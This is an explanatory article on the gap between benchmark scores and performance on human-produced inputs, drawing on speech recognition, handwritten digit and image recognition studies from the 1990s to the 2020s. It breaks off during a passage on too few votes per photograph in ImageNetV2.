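# Why AI systems do worse on inputs from people than on benchmark inputs

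## Curated inputs, human inputs and why scores differ between them

Engineers mostly use machine learning to build programs that transcribe speech, label photographs or answer questions in writing. They collect examples with known answers, and a training program adjusts a model until its outputs closely match those answers. They then score the model on a benchmark, a fixed set of inputs with known answers used to compare systems. People who use the model for their own purposes often get more errors than the score led them to expect. Benchmark inputs have usually been prepared in some way, unlike what people write, say and photograph.

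A curated input is a recording, image or piece of text that somebody scripted, selected or cleaned before it entered a training set or a test. A human-produced input is something a person writes, says or photographs for their own purpose, without preparing it for a machine. Examples include a voice message to a friend and a hurried question to a chatbot, with typos.

### How an input becomes curated

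LibriSpeech, a collection widely used to train and test speech recognisers, holds about 1,000 hours of English. All of it comes from audiobooks, so the speakers are reading written text aloud. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for librispeech_asr*, the collection's creators ranked the speakers by how many errors a speech recogniser made on their recordings, then split the list roughly in the middle. They labelled the half with fewer errors "clean" and the rest "other". Scores on the clean half therefore measure performance on speakers whom an earlier recogniser already transcribed fairly well.

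Benchmark makers usually curate photographs with a selection rule. ImageNet, the benchmark behind much of the progress in image recognition after 2010, began with pictures from web search engines. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), at least ten workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, labelled each picture, and the makers removed duplicates and labels on which the workers disagreed. The people who took the photographs weren't taking them for a benchmark, but a picture got in only if it turned up under a search term and the workers agreed on what it showed. A dim photograph of three objects on a kitchen table is unlikely to qualify.

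Text from ordinary users can still be heavily curated before it becomes a benchmark. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) describes how 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors try out and compare chatbots, were reduced to a benchmark of 500. The developers first removed duplicates, conversations of more than one turn and non-English prompts, and sorted the rest into 4,000 topics. Then a large language model (LLM), the kind of model that runs a chatbot and that learns from large amounts of text to predict and produce text, scored each prompt for quality. One criterion was whether the prompt calls for a technically accurate answer. The developers removed prompts that scored under 6 and topics that averaged under 5, and drew two prompts from each of 250 remaining topics.

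A model can also generate the input, by writing the test question or reading it out in a synthetic voice. These inputs have no human writer or speaker, although the model was trained on people's text and recordings.

Curated and human-produced inputs differ only in degree. Nearly every benchmark item began with a person who read a book aloud, took a photograph or asked a chatbot something, and people also tidy much of what they produce, for example by proofreading their emails and deleting blurred pictures. Tests differ in how many steps came between the person and the test, and in what each step removed.

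### Training and testing as averages

Training is a search for the model with the lowest average error on a sample of examples. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, a textbook on machine learning, define that average, the "empirical risk", as

(1/n) × [loss(f(x₁), y₁) + loss(f(x₂), y₂) + … + loss(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

where f is the model, each x is an input, each y is its known answer and n is the number of examples. The loss is a penalty for a bad output, in the simplest case 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. (A plain count of errors is very hard to minimise directly, so training programs usually work on a smoother formula that roughly follows it.) Every example carries the same weight, 1/n. Anything that brings the average down is useful to the search, including shortcuts, which are features that predict the answer in the benchmark but not in general.

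A test score is the same kind of average, taken over other examples. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* reduces the procedure to splitting the data in two, allowing anything on the training part, and ranking the models by their results on the test part. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions under which such a score predicts a model's error on new inputs: the test data must be independent of the model, so nobody may train on them; there must be enough of them; and they must be drawn independently from the same distribution as the new inputs.

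A distribution here is how often each kind of input occurs in a given source. For example, complete sentences are more common in audiobooks than in telephone calls, where speakers more often change their minds partway through a sentence. Distribution mismatch is a difference between the inputs in a system's training or test data and the inputs it receives in use.

The usual split into training and test data cannot reveal a mismatch between the data and the inputs a system receives in use, because both parts come from the same collection. A bigger test set does not help either. For a fresh sample from the right distribution, Hardt and Recht put the likely gap between the measured error and the true one at no more than the order of 1/√n, so a hundred times as many items make the estimate about ten times as precise. If the sample comes from the wrong distribution, the extra items only give a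 more precise estimate of the error on that distribution. The right distribution may also be hard to define. Hardt and Recht suggest trying to draw a random sample of spoken English sentences, and it is not obvious where to start.

### Word error rate

The standard score for speech recognition is the word error rate (WER), which is the number of words the recogniser substituted, deleted or inserted, divided by the number of words in the correct text. A program counts these errors after aligning the transcript with the correct text in the way that needs the fewest changes.

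Suppose a person says "could you move the team meeting to ten on Friday" and the transcript reads "could you please move the tea meeting to ten Friday". The recogniser inserted "please", substituted "tea" for "team" and deleted "on". That makes three errors in ten words, a WER of 30%. The rate can pass 100% because inserted words count as errors but do not lengthen the correct text. If a speaker says only "yes" and the transcript reads "yes it is", the WER is 200%.

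Like the other averages, WER hides the same things. The missing "on" in the example is harmless and the "tea" might confuse somebody, but each adds ten percentage points to the WER. Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Word Error Rate* that a WER of 9% on an eleven-sentence dictation could mean one wrong word in every eleven, or ten perfect sentences and one missing entirely.

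### How the better score can go to the worse model

Take two models and two kinds of input, tidy and casual. The figures are invented.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on tidy inputs | 2% | 4% |
| Errors on casual inputs | 20% | 10% |
| Overall error, 95% tidy inputs | 2.9% | 4.3% |
| Overall error, 30% tidy inputs | 14.6% | 8.2% |

The overall figures are weighted averages. For model A on the first mix, 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 20 = 2.9. If the benchmark is 95% tidy, A has a clearly lower error rate than the other model. But if only 30% of the inputs in use are tidy, a buyer who chose A because of the benchmark gets nearly 80% more errors than the other model would have made. The two models break even when about 83% of the inputs are tidy, so A falls behind well before casual inputs become the majority. The buyer could work out the average for any mix from the separate error rates,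 which is the idea behind importance weighting, but not from the single published figure of 2.9%.

Mansoor and colleagues found two products that behave much like this. Their tests of eleven speech recognisers included recordings of 107 people reading the same passage once in a normal voice and once in a whisper. Zoom Scribe's WER rose from 0.9% on the normal readings to 25.0% on the whispered ones, and nearly all of its errors there were missing words. The WER of OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe rose only from 1.3% to 2.1%. From these figures, Zoom's small lead would disappear once about 2% of the words were whispered. Both versions are read speech from a soundproofed studio, so this is a fairly extreme comparison of two curated inputs. Still, it shows that a score on normal speech can be a poor predictor of scores on other speech.

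A reversal requires each model to be ahead on one kind of input. If A made fewer errors on both, it would lead on any mix of them, and something close to this seems to be the normal case in image recognition. Freiesleben and Zezulka review a number of studies that tested ImageNet models on other collections of photographs. The scores fell a good deal, sometimes after quite small changes, but the order of the models mostly held. They conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which model is better, but not about how often a model will be wrong on photographs in general. That is enough for choosing between two models, but deciding whether either is good enough for a job requires the error rate itself.

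### Three causes of a lower score

A model can do worse on human-produced inputs than on a benchmark for several reasons. The inputs may belong to kinds that were rare or absent in training, in which case training on more of them would help. They may also be harder. A mumbled word is difficult for any listener, so a source with more mumbling will produce more errors even if the training data contained plenty of it. Or the answer key may be wrong, so that correct outputs count as errors. Deliberate attacks, in which someone alters an input to make a system fail, are a different problem.

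Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, offer a way to divide up a drop in accuracy. Their example is a model that predicts from census data whether a person has a job. It trained on people in West Virginia, where it is right 70% of the time, and in Maryland it is right 61% of the time. The method first looks for the sort of people that both states have. A second model learns to tell from the data alone which state a person lives in, and the people it cannot place with confidence form the shared group. The nine points then fall into three parts:

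- The change in error from all of West Virginia to the shared group, with West Virginia's outcomes. A large value means that Maryland has more of the people who were already hard to predict.
- The change in error within the shared group when Maryland's outcomes replace West Virginia's. Here the same description of a person goes with a different answer.
- The change in error from the shared group to all of Maryland, with Maryland's outcomes. A large value means that the model fails on people of a kind it seldom or never saw in training.

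The first part corresponds to harder inputs and the last to different ones. Cai and colleagues list several possible causes of the middle part, including a change in measurement error, so the effect of using different rules to make two tests' answer keys would appear there. Giving some existing examples more weight may be enough to address the first part, while the last requires new data on the missing groups. Cai and colleagues warn that the line between the first and last parts is somewhat arbitrary. This applies to speech and text too, where unusual inputs are often hard.

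Benchmark answer keys contain enough errors to affect scores. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) reports that, on average, at least 3.3% of the labels in ten popular test sets were wrong. A program flagged suspicious labels, and people then reviewed them. Even a model that always gave the right answer would have lost about three points on average. Correcting the labels did not change the ranking of the models.

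Sometimes a test has two defensible answer keys. For their dictation test, Mansoor and colleagues wrote 106 messages and had a member of the team read them aloud. The reader departed from the script in 85 of them, with repeated words, self-corrections and similar slips. The researchers scored the same transcripts once against the script and once against a record of what the reader had said. Every system's default setting keeps the speaker's slips, and in that setting its word error rate (WER) on messages recorded in a quiet room was 2.2 to 4.0 points lower against the spoken record. A comparison between WER on scripted speech and WER on free conversation can therefore depend on how each key treats "um" and "no, sorry, Thursday".

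A review of SWE-bench, a benchmark for coding agents (LLMs set up to edit software), shows how to tell faulty tasks from hard ones. Each agent receives an issue, which is a bug report or request posted on the code-sharing site GitHub, and has to change the program accordingly. The change counts as correct if it passes tests that the agent never sees. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 of these tasks. Three developers checked each task, and one objection was enough to reject it. They flagged 38.3% for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might fail a valid solution, and 68.3% of the tasks were removed. OpenAI's model GPT-4o solved 16% of the original benchmark and 33.2% of the 500 tasks in the new version. If the review had removed only hard tasks, success rates among tasks of equal difficulty would have stayed the same.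 They rose, most clearly among the easier tasks, which were the most numerous. This suggests that the review also removed tasks no agent could have passed.

This screening still missed many faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of the 138 tasks, out of 500, that a later model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. Engineers found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Because of how the tasks were selected, that percentage is far too high for the benchmark as a whole, but it still amounts to about 82 tasks, or one in six of the full 500.

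The 38.3% with vague descriptions do not fit neatly under any one cause. They are unfair as test questions because a hidden test accepts only one reading of a request that allows several, and the agent cannot ask which was meant. But people also write this way to colleagues who know the project, so filtering them out makes the scoring fairer but the benchmark less like the requests developers send.

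## Handwritten digits and read speech in the 1990s

An early measurement of the gap came from the US Census Bureau's search for a machine that could read handwritten forms. Bureau staff had heard for almost three decades that such machines were nearly ready. In the late 1980s they asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, to help check this claim, and in 1992 the two agencies invited companies and universities to test their systems. *The First Census Optical Character Recognition System Conference* (Wilkinson, Geist and colleagues, 1992) reports that 26 organisations sent results from more than 45 systems. NIST had cut the characters out of the forms, so the systems only had to identify one character at a time.

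### Census staff and high-school students

Each entrant received an optional training set of more than 300,000 characters from 2,100 writers. The writers were permanent Census Bureau field staff who had copied printed digits and letters into boxes on a sample form. The test characters came from 500 high-school students, who filled in a similar form during a maths or science lesson.

Neither group was writing for its own purpose, since the form explained that the samples were for testing computers. But the staff probably took more care, since they were returning the forms to their employer and the set excludes the 1,300 colleagues who never sent theirs back. The students had no choice about taking part, and Wilkinson and colleagues thought their attitude was probably closer to that of the general public filling in a census form.

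About half of the systems misread fewer than 5% of the test digits. The best got 1.56% wrong, almost exactly the error rate of a person who sorted the first 10,000 digits at about two a second. But most participants remarked that the test characters looked different from the training characters and were harder to read. Many more of the students than the staff put a bar through their sevens, as Europeans do. Kodak entered two versions of one system that differed only in that the second was also trained on crossed sevens, which lowered the error rate from 4.7% to 4.1%. After the conference, the German company AEG repeated the test with its own training collection in place of the staff characters, and its error rate fell from 3.4% to 2.9%.

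### Training on one group and testing on the other

The students' digits might have been harder for any system, or just unlike the training digits. Grother (1993), in *Cross Validation Comparison of NIST OCR Databases*, tried to find out which by training on each group in turn. He divided 500 writers from each group into ten blocks of 50. To score a group against itself, he trained on nine blocks and tested on the tenth, repeating this until every block had served as the test. To score one group against the other, he trained on 450 writers from the first and tested on all ten blocks of the second.

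The classifier was the same throughout. It reduced each image to 48 numbers that capture most of the variation between digits, then compared these with the stored training examples and gave the closest ones the most weight. The error rates were:

| | Tested on staff | Tested on students |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on staff | 1.7% | 6.8% |
| Trained on students | 3.5% | 3.8% |

(The summary at the head of Grother's report gives 3.5% for both figures in the bottom row. The difference between them is small enough to be chance.)

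Training on other students' digits instead of the staff's cut the error rate on students' digits from 6.8% to 3.8%. So about 3 of the 5.1 points between the two figures in the top row came from what the staff examples lacked. The other 2.1 points remain when each group has its own training set, which suggests that the students' digits were also somewhat harder or more varied. A separate measurement of how much the pixels differ from image to image was 11% higher for the students.

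A classifier trained on students' digits did about as well on the staff's digits as on other students', while one trained on the staff's digits made four times as many errors on students' digits as on those of other staff. Grother inferred that the student collection contained most of the staff's ways of writing a digit, plus others that the staff collection lacked. This matters to anyone who collects examples from careful, cooperative people because they are easy to recruit. Testing on more people like them will even favour the narrower training set. Here, the classifier trained on staff had half the error rate of the one trained on students when both were tested on staff (1.7% against 3.5%).

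The two training sets therefore behave like the invented models A and B in the previous section. By Grother's figures, the staff set gives the lower overall error when staff write more than about 62% of the digits, and the student set is better below that share. Training on the more varied student digits doubled the error on the tidy staff digits.

Grother was cautious about the cause because two different programs had cut the digits out of the forms. The older one, which handled the staff's forms, failed more often, mainly where characters touched. Each group of 500 writers could have yielded 65,000 digits. The older program extracted 53,449 from the staff's forms, and the newer one extracted 58,646 from the students' forms. The staff's digits may look clean partly because the older program failed to extract the messiest ones.

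Letters did not follow the same pattern as digits, because each classifier did worse on the group it had not been trained on. On capitals, the staff-trained classifier had an error rate of 14.2% on staff and 19.4% on students, and the student-trained one had 16.5% on students and 19.3% on staff. Lower-case letters gave a similar result. Grother wrote that this weakened the case for attributing the digit results to differences between the writers, which he called only a possible explanation. On digits, capitals and lower-case letters, the classifier trained on a group always had a lower error rate on that group than the other classifier did, by between 1.8 and 6.3 percentage points.

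### How MNIST mixed the two groups

Most people who have trained a program to read digits have used these same forms without knowing it. In 1994 Yann LeCun, Corinna Cortes and Chris Burges turned them into MNIST, which remained a standard benchmark for more than twenty years. They wanted the training and test sets to have similar distributions. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) matched the MNIST images one by one to the NIST originals to trace how this was done.

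The makers of MNIST split the 500 students into two groups of 250 and put one group's digits in a new training set and the other's in a new test set, which gave nearly 30,000 digits in each. They then added digits written by staff until each set had 60,000, making sure that no writer appeared in both. They shrank the images to a common size and centred them. They released only 10,000 of the test images, half written by students and half by staff.

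This fixed a fault in the 1992 test, where a poor score could mean either a poor method or a training set with too few crossed sevens. On MNIST, every method trains on digits drawn from the same mixture as the test digits, so a difference between two scores is evidence of a difference between the methods. That was the right design for researchers who wanted to compare ways of learning.

Mixing the two groups also hid the original problem. The contrast between 1.7% and 6.8% appears only when the groups are kept separate, and an MNIST score is a single average over both. That average also makes systems look more accurate than they are on the students' digits. The staff half of the released test set comes from 48 people, and according to Yadav and Bottou these very clean digits add little to the total error. They trained a neural network from the 1990s on MNIST and measured an error of 0.82%.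 If nearly all of those errors fell on the students' half, the rate for students was close to 1.6%.

Users of MNIST could not check this because the files did not record who wrote each digit. The reconstruction restored that information in 2019, but *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges* (Wagstaff, 2026) still lists as open questions whether some writers' digits are harder to read and which collection methods made the digits easier or harder.

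Yadav and Bottou also recreated the 50,000 test digits that the makers of MNIST never released. These come from the same two groups, so they show how well an MNIST score predicts the error on new digits when the distribution hardly changes. The network's error rose from 0.82% to 1.08%. Other kinds of model also did slightly worse, and their ranking stayed almost the same.

MNIST's training and test sets were alike, but a model trained on that mixture could still do much worse on a third group of writers. Seewald (2012), in *On the Brittleness of Handwritten Digit Recognition Models*, trained a similar network on MNIST and measured an error of 0.74% on the usual test set, 3.48% on digits from US postal envelopes, and 8.24% on digits he had collected from university students. He had first converted the postal and student digits to MNIST's format, though he thought small differences in image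 processing might still explain part of the rise. When he trained the network on fewer than 1,900 of the university students' digits, its error on other students from the same course was 5.73%. This training set was about one-thirtieth the size of MNIST's, but it worked better because it came from the same source as the test digits.

MNIST also presents digits singly, whereas people usually write them as part of a longer number. Wagstaff assembled five-digit US postal codes from the NIST images, taking all the digits of each code from one writer. A network that misread 0.83% of single MNIST digits got 3.0% of the codes wrong. The error rate is higher mostly because one misread digit makes the whole code wrong. If errors were independent, 4.1% of the codes would have been wrong. Wagstaff suggests that the actual figure is lower because postal codes contain a different mix of digits. The mix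 of writers may also have helped, since staff wrote half of the MNIST test digits but were most of the writers whose digits Wagstaff used.

### Read sentences and telephone calls

Speech researchers of the same period worked mostly with people reading aloud, because read speech was much cheaper to collect and the researchers could control the words and the grammar, according to Butzberger, Murveit and colleagues in *Spontaneous Speech Effects In Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition Applications*. One widely used collection, Resource Management, consisted of questions to a naval database. Its makers wrote the questions from a fixed vocabulary and threw out any recording in which the reader hesitated or corrected a slip. Word error rates on it were around 5%. When people made up their own questions about airline flights, the rates were above 10%.

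Speech recognition was far worse on telephone conversations. In the main collection, Switchboard, pairs of strangers discussed an assigned topic. The first attempts to transcribe these calls automatically had error rates of 80% or more, in some cases over 90%.

Lippmann (1997), in *Speech recognition by machines and humans*, gathered the best published results on six collections and set them beside the results of human listeners. Some of his comparisons were:

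| Material | Machine errors | Human errors |
|---|---|---|
| Strings of read digits (share of strings with an error) | 0.72% | 0.009% |
| Read questions to a naval database | 3.6% | 0.1% |
| Read business news, close microphone | 6.6% | about 0.4% |
| Read business news, cheap microphone | about 24% | 0.8% |
| Telephone conversation | 43% | 4% |

The comparison is rough for both machines and people. The machine figures come from the best recogniser for each collection, each tuned to its own material, and no single system could have produced them all. The human figures for business news come from a majority vote among three listeners, which removes errors caused by lapses of attention. For telephone conversation, Lippmann used the error rate of the court reporters and temporary workers who had made the transcripts, measured against carefully checked versions.

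People also made about ten times as many errors on telephone conversation as on read news, so conversation is harder for any listener. Whether the machines fell further behind depends on how one counts. On read news with a good microphone they made about 16 times as many errors as people did, and on conversation about 11 times as many. In percentage points, however, the distance grew from about 6 to 39, and a person who has to correct the transcript will notice the points. The human figure also shows that the recordings contained enough information to recover about 96 words in 100. (Comparisons with human transcribers came back two decades later, in the claims of human-level transcription that began in 2016.)

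### The same words, spoken and read

A telephone conversation differs from a newspaper sentence read aloud in several ways. The line carries less of the sound, the grammar is looser, and people speak differently when they make up the words as they go. In 1995 researchers at SRI International, a research institute in California, isolated the last difference with a paired test, which presents the same task in two forms so that only the form differs.

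The speakers first held spontaneous conversations over the telephone. Later they read transcripts of those conversations aloud and also acted them out as if speaking freely. Ostendorf, Byrne and colleagues report in *Modeling Systematic Variations in Pronunciation via a Language-Dependent Hidden Speaking Mode* that the word error rate was 52.6% for the spontaneous speech, 37.4% for the acted version and 28.8% for the read version.

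All three versions had the same speakers and word sequences and went over a telephone channel, so rare words, loose grammar and unusual voices cannot explain the 23.8-point difference in error rate between spontaneous and read speech. The difference has to come from how people said the words. Speaking style still leaves many errors unexplained. Even the read version had an error rate of 28.8%, several times the rate for read news in a quiet room, and the telephone and the conversational wording may well have contributed to this.

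In the acted version, speakers imitated conversations they had just had themselves, yet they reproduced only about a third of the extra errors. Using scripts or actors to imitate conversation may therefore miss much of what makes real conversation hard to recognise. *Pronunciation variant analysis using speaking style parallel corpus* (Nakajima, Hirano and colleagues, 2001) made the same kind of comparison in Japanese and also found spontaneous speech harder to recognise, so the effect isn't limited to English or to SRI's recogniser.

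Ostendorf and colleagues blamed many of the errors on reduced sounds. People may say "because" with a full first vowel or a weak one, or drop the first syllable. Short grammatical words can shrink to a few milliseconds. Speakers tend to articulate a new word more clearly than one that has come up before, and they often mumble towards the end of a topic. In *Transforming Spontaneous to Read Speech*, Ellis (2005) aligned SRI's spontaneous and read recordings and found signs of reduction in the sound itself, although the differences between speakers were much larger.

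Speaking rate was the other main suspected cause. Earlier studies had linked fast speech to more recognition errors. Ostendorf and colleagues searched more than 100 features of the sound for ones that would predict where a recogniser would make errors, and found that speaking rate and the presence of silence were the most useful.

One remedy is to list more pronunciations for each word in the recogniser's dictionary, but a shortened word sounds like many other words, so every added pronunciation also creates new chances for confusion. In one system, the extra entries cut WER from 39.0% to 38.4%, and to 37.6% once the researchers weighted each pronunciation by its likelihood. In another system, which used those entries for its 100 most common words, WER rose from 47.0% to 47.5%. Ostendorf and colleagues proposed letting the dictionary vary with the style of speech from one word to the next,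 but had not yet tested this in a working recogniser.

In an earlier paired test at SRI, Butzberger and colleagues compared 241 spontaneous airline questions with the same speakers' readings of them. WER was 43% for the spontaneous versions and 33% for the read ones. (Both figures are high because the researchers had switched off the recogniser's model of likely word sequences.) Spontaneous questions that contained an "um", a long pause, a self-correction or a similar break had a WER of 56%. The fluent ones had a WER of 32%, no worse than the read versions. The breaks therefore accounted for the whole difference in this test, whereas the speakers' pronunciation seems to have mattered a good deal in the 1995 test. This may be because the people asking about flights were speaking to a machine in an office, while the people in the 1995 test were speaking to each other. Butzberger and colleagues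 note that speakers in the airline task often over-pronounced their words to get past the system's mistakes.

Butzberger and colleagues then changed the training data. WER on spontaneous questions was 14.6% after training on about 16,900 recordings, nearly all of them read speech, and 10.2% after training on about 7,500, nearly all spontaneous. The researchers checked whether the smaller set covered more combinations of sounds, and found the coverage about equal. Adding the read recordings from outside the airline task to all the airline data left WER at 9.6%. Training on spontaneous speech also nearly eliminated confusions between "for" and "four", which were common in a recogniser trained on read speech. The researchers believed this was because people talking freely say something more like "fer".

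These results resemble Grother's. Some of the difficulty came from the inputs, but much of it came from the training set. A smaller but more suitable training set helped more than a larger one.

### Dragon's skipped frames

Developers had fitted their shortcuts to read speech, as well as their training data. Computers were slow, so developers looked for work that a recogniser could leave out. Dragon Systems, a Massachusetts company that made dictation software, divided audio into short frames, one every 10 milliseconds. It trained its recogniser on all the frames but dropped every other one when transcribing. Peskin, Gillick and colleagues write in *Progress in Recognizing Conversational Telephone Speech* that on read speech, such as newspaper sentences, this had saved a good deal of time and reduced accuracy relatively little.

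On Switchboard the cost was much higher. Peskin and colleagues put this down to the greater variation in speed. A sound that lasts 30 ms fills three frames at the full rate, but only one or two if the recogniser skips every second frame. The company went back to using every frame, and at about the same time it redesigned the search step that quickly picks out candidate words. Together the two changes cut WER from 45.4% to 41.4% when the recogniser used a bigram model, which predicts each word from the one before it. The results with a trigram model, which uses the two words before, show how much each change contributed:

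| | Bigram model | Trigram model |
|---|---|---|
| Every other frame, old search | 45.4% | 43.9% |
| Every other frame, new search | not reported | 43.4% |
| Every frame, new search | 41.4% | 39.9% |

The new search alone accounts for half a point, and the full frame rate for the other 3.5, although Dragon also retuned the recogniser for the new rate, which may account for a little of the 3.5. The search also contributed indirectly, because it saved enough time to process twice as many frames. For comparison, increasing the training audio from 60 hours to 170 lowered WER by another 1.5 points in the bigram version.

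Peskin and colleagues give no error rates for skipping frames on read speech, so the evidence for the contrast is partly the company's own statement. Still, the case shows how reducing computation can barely affect accuracy on curated inputs but lower it considerably on others. Researchers later had the same concern about compressed neural networks, which engineers have made smaller or faster. A developer who had tested only on newspaper sentences would have had little reason to stop skipping frames.

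Switchboard was still tidier than most telephone calls. After making several more improvements to its recogniser, Dragon tested it on 20 new Switchboard recordings and 20 from CallHome, a collection of international calls between friends and relatives. WER was 39.1% on Switchboard and 50.3% on CallHome. About 3.9% of the words in CallHome were missing from the recogniser's vocabulary, three times the share in Switchboard. The telephone lines also differed, so this test, unlike SRI's, does not show how much of the increase came from the way people talk to friends and relatives.

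## Photographs and object recognition, 2011–2020

By 2011, object recognition researchers had about a dozen popular collections of labelled photographs for training and testing. Most of the makers had tried to cover the visual world as broadly as they could, and most had taken their pictures from the internet, so a program trained on one collection should have worked about as well on another. Hardly anyone had published a test of this. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) first tested whether a program could tell the collections apart, then used six of them to test how well programs trained on one collection worked on the others.

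### Guessing the collection

Torralba and Efros took 1,000 photographs from each of twelve collections and trained a classifier to identify which collection a photograph came from. If all twelve had been equally broad samples of the same world, the classifier could have done no better than chance, about 8%. It was right 39% of the time, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training photographs.

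Part of this is to be expected, because some collections consist of street scenes, others of single objects, and one shows household items against a black background. So Torralba and Efros cut out the cars from five collections and repeated the test on the cars alone. The classifier got 61% right, where chance was 20%. Among the cars that were easiest to match to their collection, those from Caltech-101 mostly faced sideways, and many of ImageNet's were racing cars. Small objects often hid part of the cars in LabelMe, a collection that researchers had put together themselves.

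### Training on one collection and testing on another

Torralba and Efros checked whether such differences reduce accuracy by training six programs to pick out photographs containing a car, each on a different collection. They trained each program on 500 photographs with a car and 2,000 without, then tested it on all six collections. The score, average precision, is high if the program ranks the photographs with cars above the rest. A perfect ranking scores 100, and a random one would have scored about 5 here.

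| Collection | Trained and tested on it | Trained on it, tested on the other five | Trained on the other five, tested on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUN09 | 28.2 | 19.8 | 10.6 |
| LabelMe | 34.0 | 24.5 | 28.5 |
| PASCAL VOC | 35.2 | 32.6 | 22.7 |
| ImageNet | 57.4 | 34.4 | 29.4 |
| Caltech-101 | 96.9 | 26.7 | 39.4 |
| MSRC | 68.4 | 26.8 | 34.1 |
| Average | 53.4 | 27.5 | 27.5 |

This experiment extends Grother's work with handwritten digits from two groups to six. Each test set has the same weight in all three averages, so differences in difficulty between the test sets cancel out. The fall from 53.4 to 27.5 must therefore come from the mismatch between training and test photographs.

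Single rows are harder to interpret because some collections are easier than others. The program trained on PASCAL VOC scored only slightly lower on other collections (32.6) than on PASCAL itself (35.2) because some of the others are easy. On PASCAL's own test, programs trained elsewhere scored 12.5 points lower than the one trained on PASCAL. When the task was to find people instead of cars, the program trained on ImageNet scored higher on other collections (an average of 33.9) than on ImageNet itself (20.7), because the people in Caltech-101 and MSRC were easier to find.

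Torralba and Efros also compared how much training examples from different collections helped on the same test. On PASCAL's test for locating cars, one example from LabelMe helped as much as 0.26 of an example from PASCAL. Because scores rise slowly with the amount of data, they estimated that a modest improvement would take about ten times the 1,250 examples PASCAL already had, which is equivalent to nearly 50,000 examples from LabelMe.

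Torralba and Efros suspected several causes. A keyword search returns only certain kinds of picture, and photographers tend to frame an object in the same way. In 2011 nearly all the mugs in Google's image search had their handles on the right. Labellers also disagree about where one category ends and another begins. Another cause is the choice of photographs without the object. If the training photographs show boats only on water, and few show water without boats, a program may learn to detect water instead of boats. A later section explains why training tends to produce such shortcuts. In a related test, Torralba and Efros took the car-free examples from all six collections instead of one. The scores of the programs trained on SUN09, LabelMe and PASCAL fell by 16% to 20%, while the score of the one trained on ImageNet did not fall. They thought ImageNet's score held steady because its car-free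 photographs were already so varied.

Torralba and Efros partly accepted the argument that the algorithms are to blame rather than the collections, since people also learn to see in a limited environment and cope well outside it. But they pointed out that if every car in a collection is a racing car seen from behind, no reasonable algorithm will recognise the side of a family saloon. Their programs also predate the neural networks that became dominant in object recognition after 2012, so their results don't show much about how those networks would do.

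### How a photograph got into ImageNet

Most of the new networks learned from ImageNet, whose test set has 50,000 photographs in 1,000 categories. Its makers collected pictures from web searches, including searches of Flickr, a photo-sharing site. They showed the results in grids of 48 to workers on Mechanical Turk, who clicked on every photograph that fitted the category. The makers kept a photograph when enough workers agreed on what it showed. The share of workers who click on a photograph is its selection frequency.

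Each step favours some photographs over others. Flickr holds pictures that people wanted to share, and Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) argue in *ObjectNet* that this leaves out many kinds of background, lighting and position. Somebody who photographs the underside of a kettle to ask about a spare part is unlikely to upload the picture to Flickr. If they did, they might not label it "kettle", and the search would miss it. If the search found it, some workers would fail to recognise the kettle, and the picture would lose votes. The photographs of chairs that remain tend to show them upright, in ordinary rooms, from one of a few angles.

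Workers were told to accept objects that were partly hidden or surrounded by clutter, but a worker who cannot tell what a photograph shows will not click on it.

### A second ImageNet test set

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, measured how much the networks depended on this process by repeating it to build a new test set, ImageNetV2. They searched Flickr for photographs uploaded at about the same time as the originals and gave workers nearly the same task, with at least ten workers judging each photograph. They hid some of the original test photographs in every grid to measure the selection frequencies of old and new photographs under the same conditions. For each category, they then picked ten new photographs whose selection frequencies matched those of the old ones, and removed wrong labels by hand.

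Every network scored lower on the new photographs than on the old ones, by roughly 11 to 14 percentage points, whereas a perfect copy of the old set would have produced about the same scores. The best score on the old photographs was 82.9%, and the network that achieved it scored 72.2% on the new ones. The score of AlexNet, the network that started the boom in 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. Recht and colleagues equate the loss with about five years of progress.

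Chance cannot explain a drop of this size, because with 10,000 photographs it should move a score by no more than about one point. A more worrying possibility was that researchers had overused the old test set. For almost a decade they had kept whatever changes raised their scores on the same 50,000 photographs, and some of those changes might have helped on nothing else. The newest networks would then have gained less on the new photographs than on the old ones. Instead, the scores of all the networks lay close to a straight line:

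accuracy on new photographs = 1.11 × accuracy on old photographs − 20.2

Each additional point on the old test set corresponded to slightly more than one on the new set, and the ranking hardly changed. Recht and colleagues could not rule out that overuse of the old test set had caused an equal drop in every network's score, but they thought it more likely that the new photographs were somewhat harder. They made two more test sets from the same pool of candidate photographs to see how much the selection mattered.

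| How they chose the photographs | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the original test set |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original test set | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At random from those with at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The ten with the highest frequency in each category | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three sets came from Flickr and had labels checked by hand, yet the choice between them changed accuracy by about 14 points. That is as wide as the range of accuracy across nearly all the networks published after AlexNet. Benchmark builders have to decide how much agreement to require among the people checking labels, and that decision alone can make the same network look excellent or mediocre.

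The top row is puzzling, however. In the same experiment, the original photographs had an average selection frequency of 71%, slightly below the matched set's 73%. If workers found the new photographs at least as easy to recognise, it is not obvious why the networks did so much worse on them.

### Too few votes

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the unexplained drop in accuracy to how few workers judged each photograph. Ten votes give only a rough estimate of the share of people who would select a photograph, so a mediocre photograph will sometimes get eight votes by luck.

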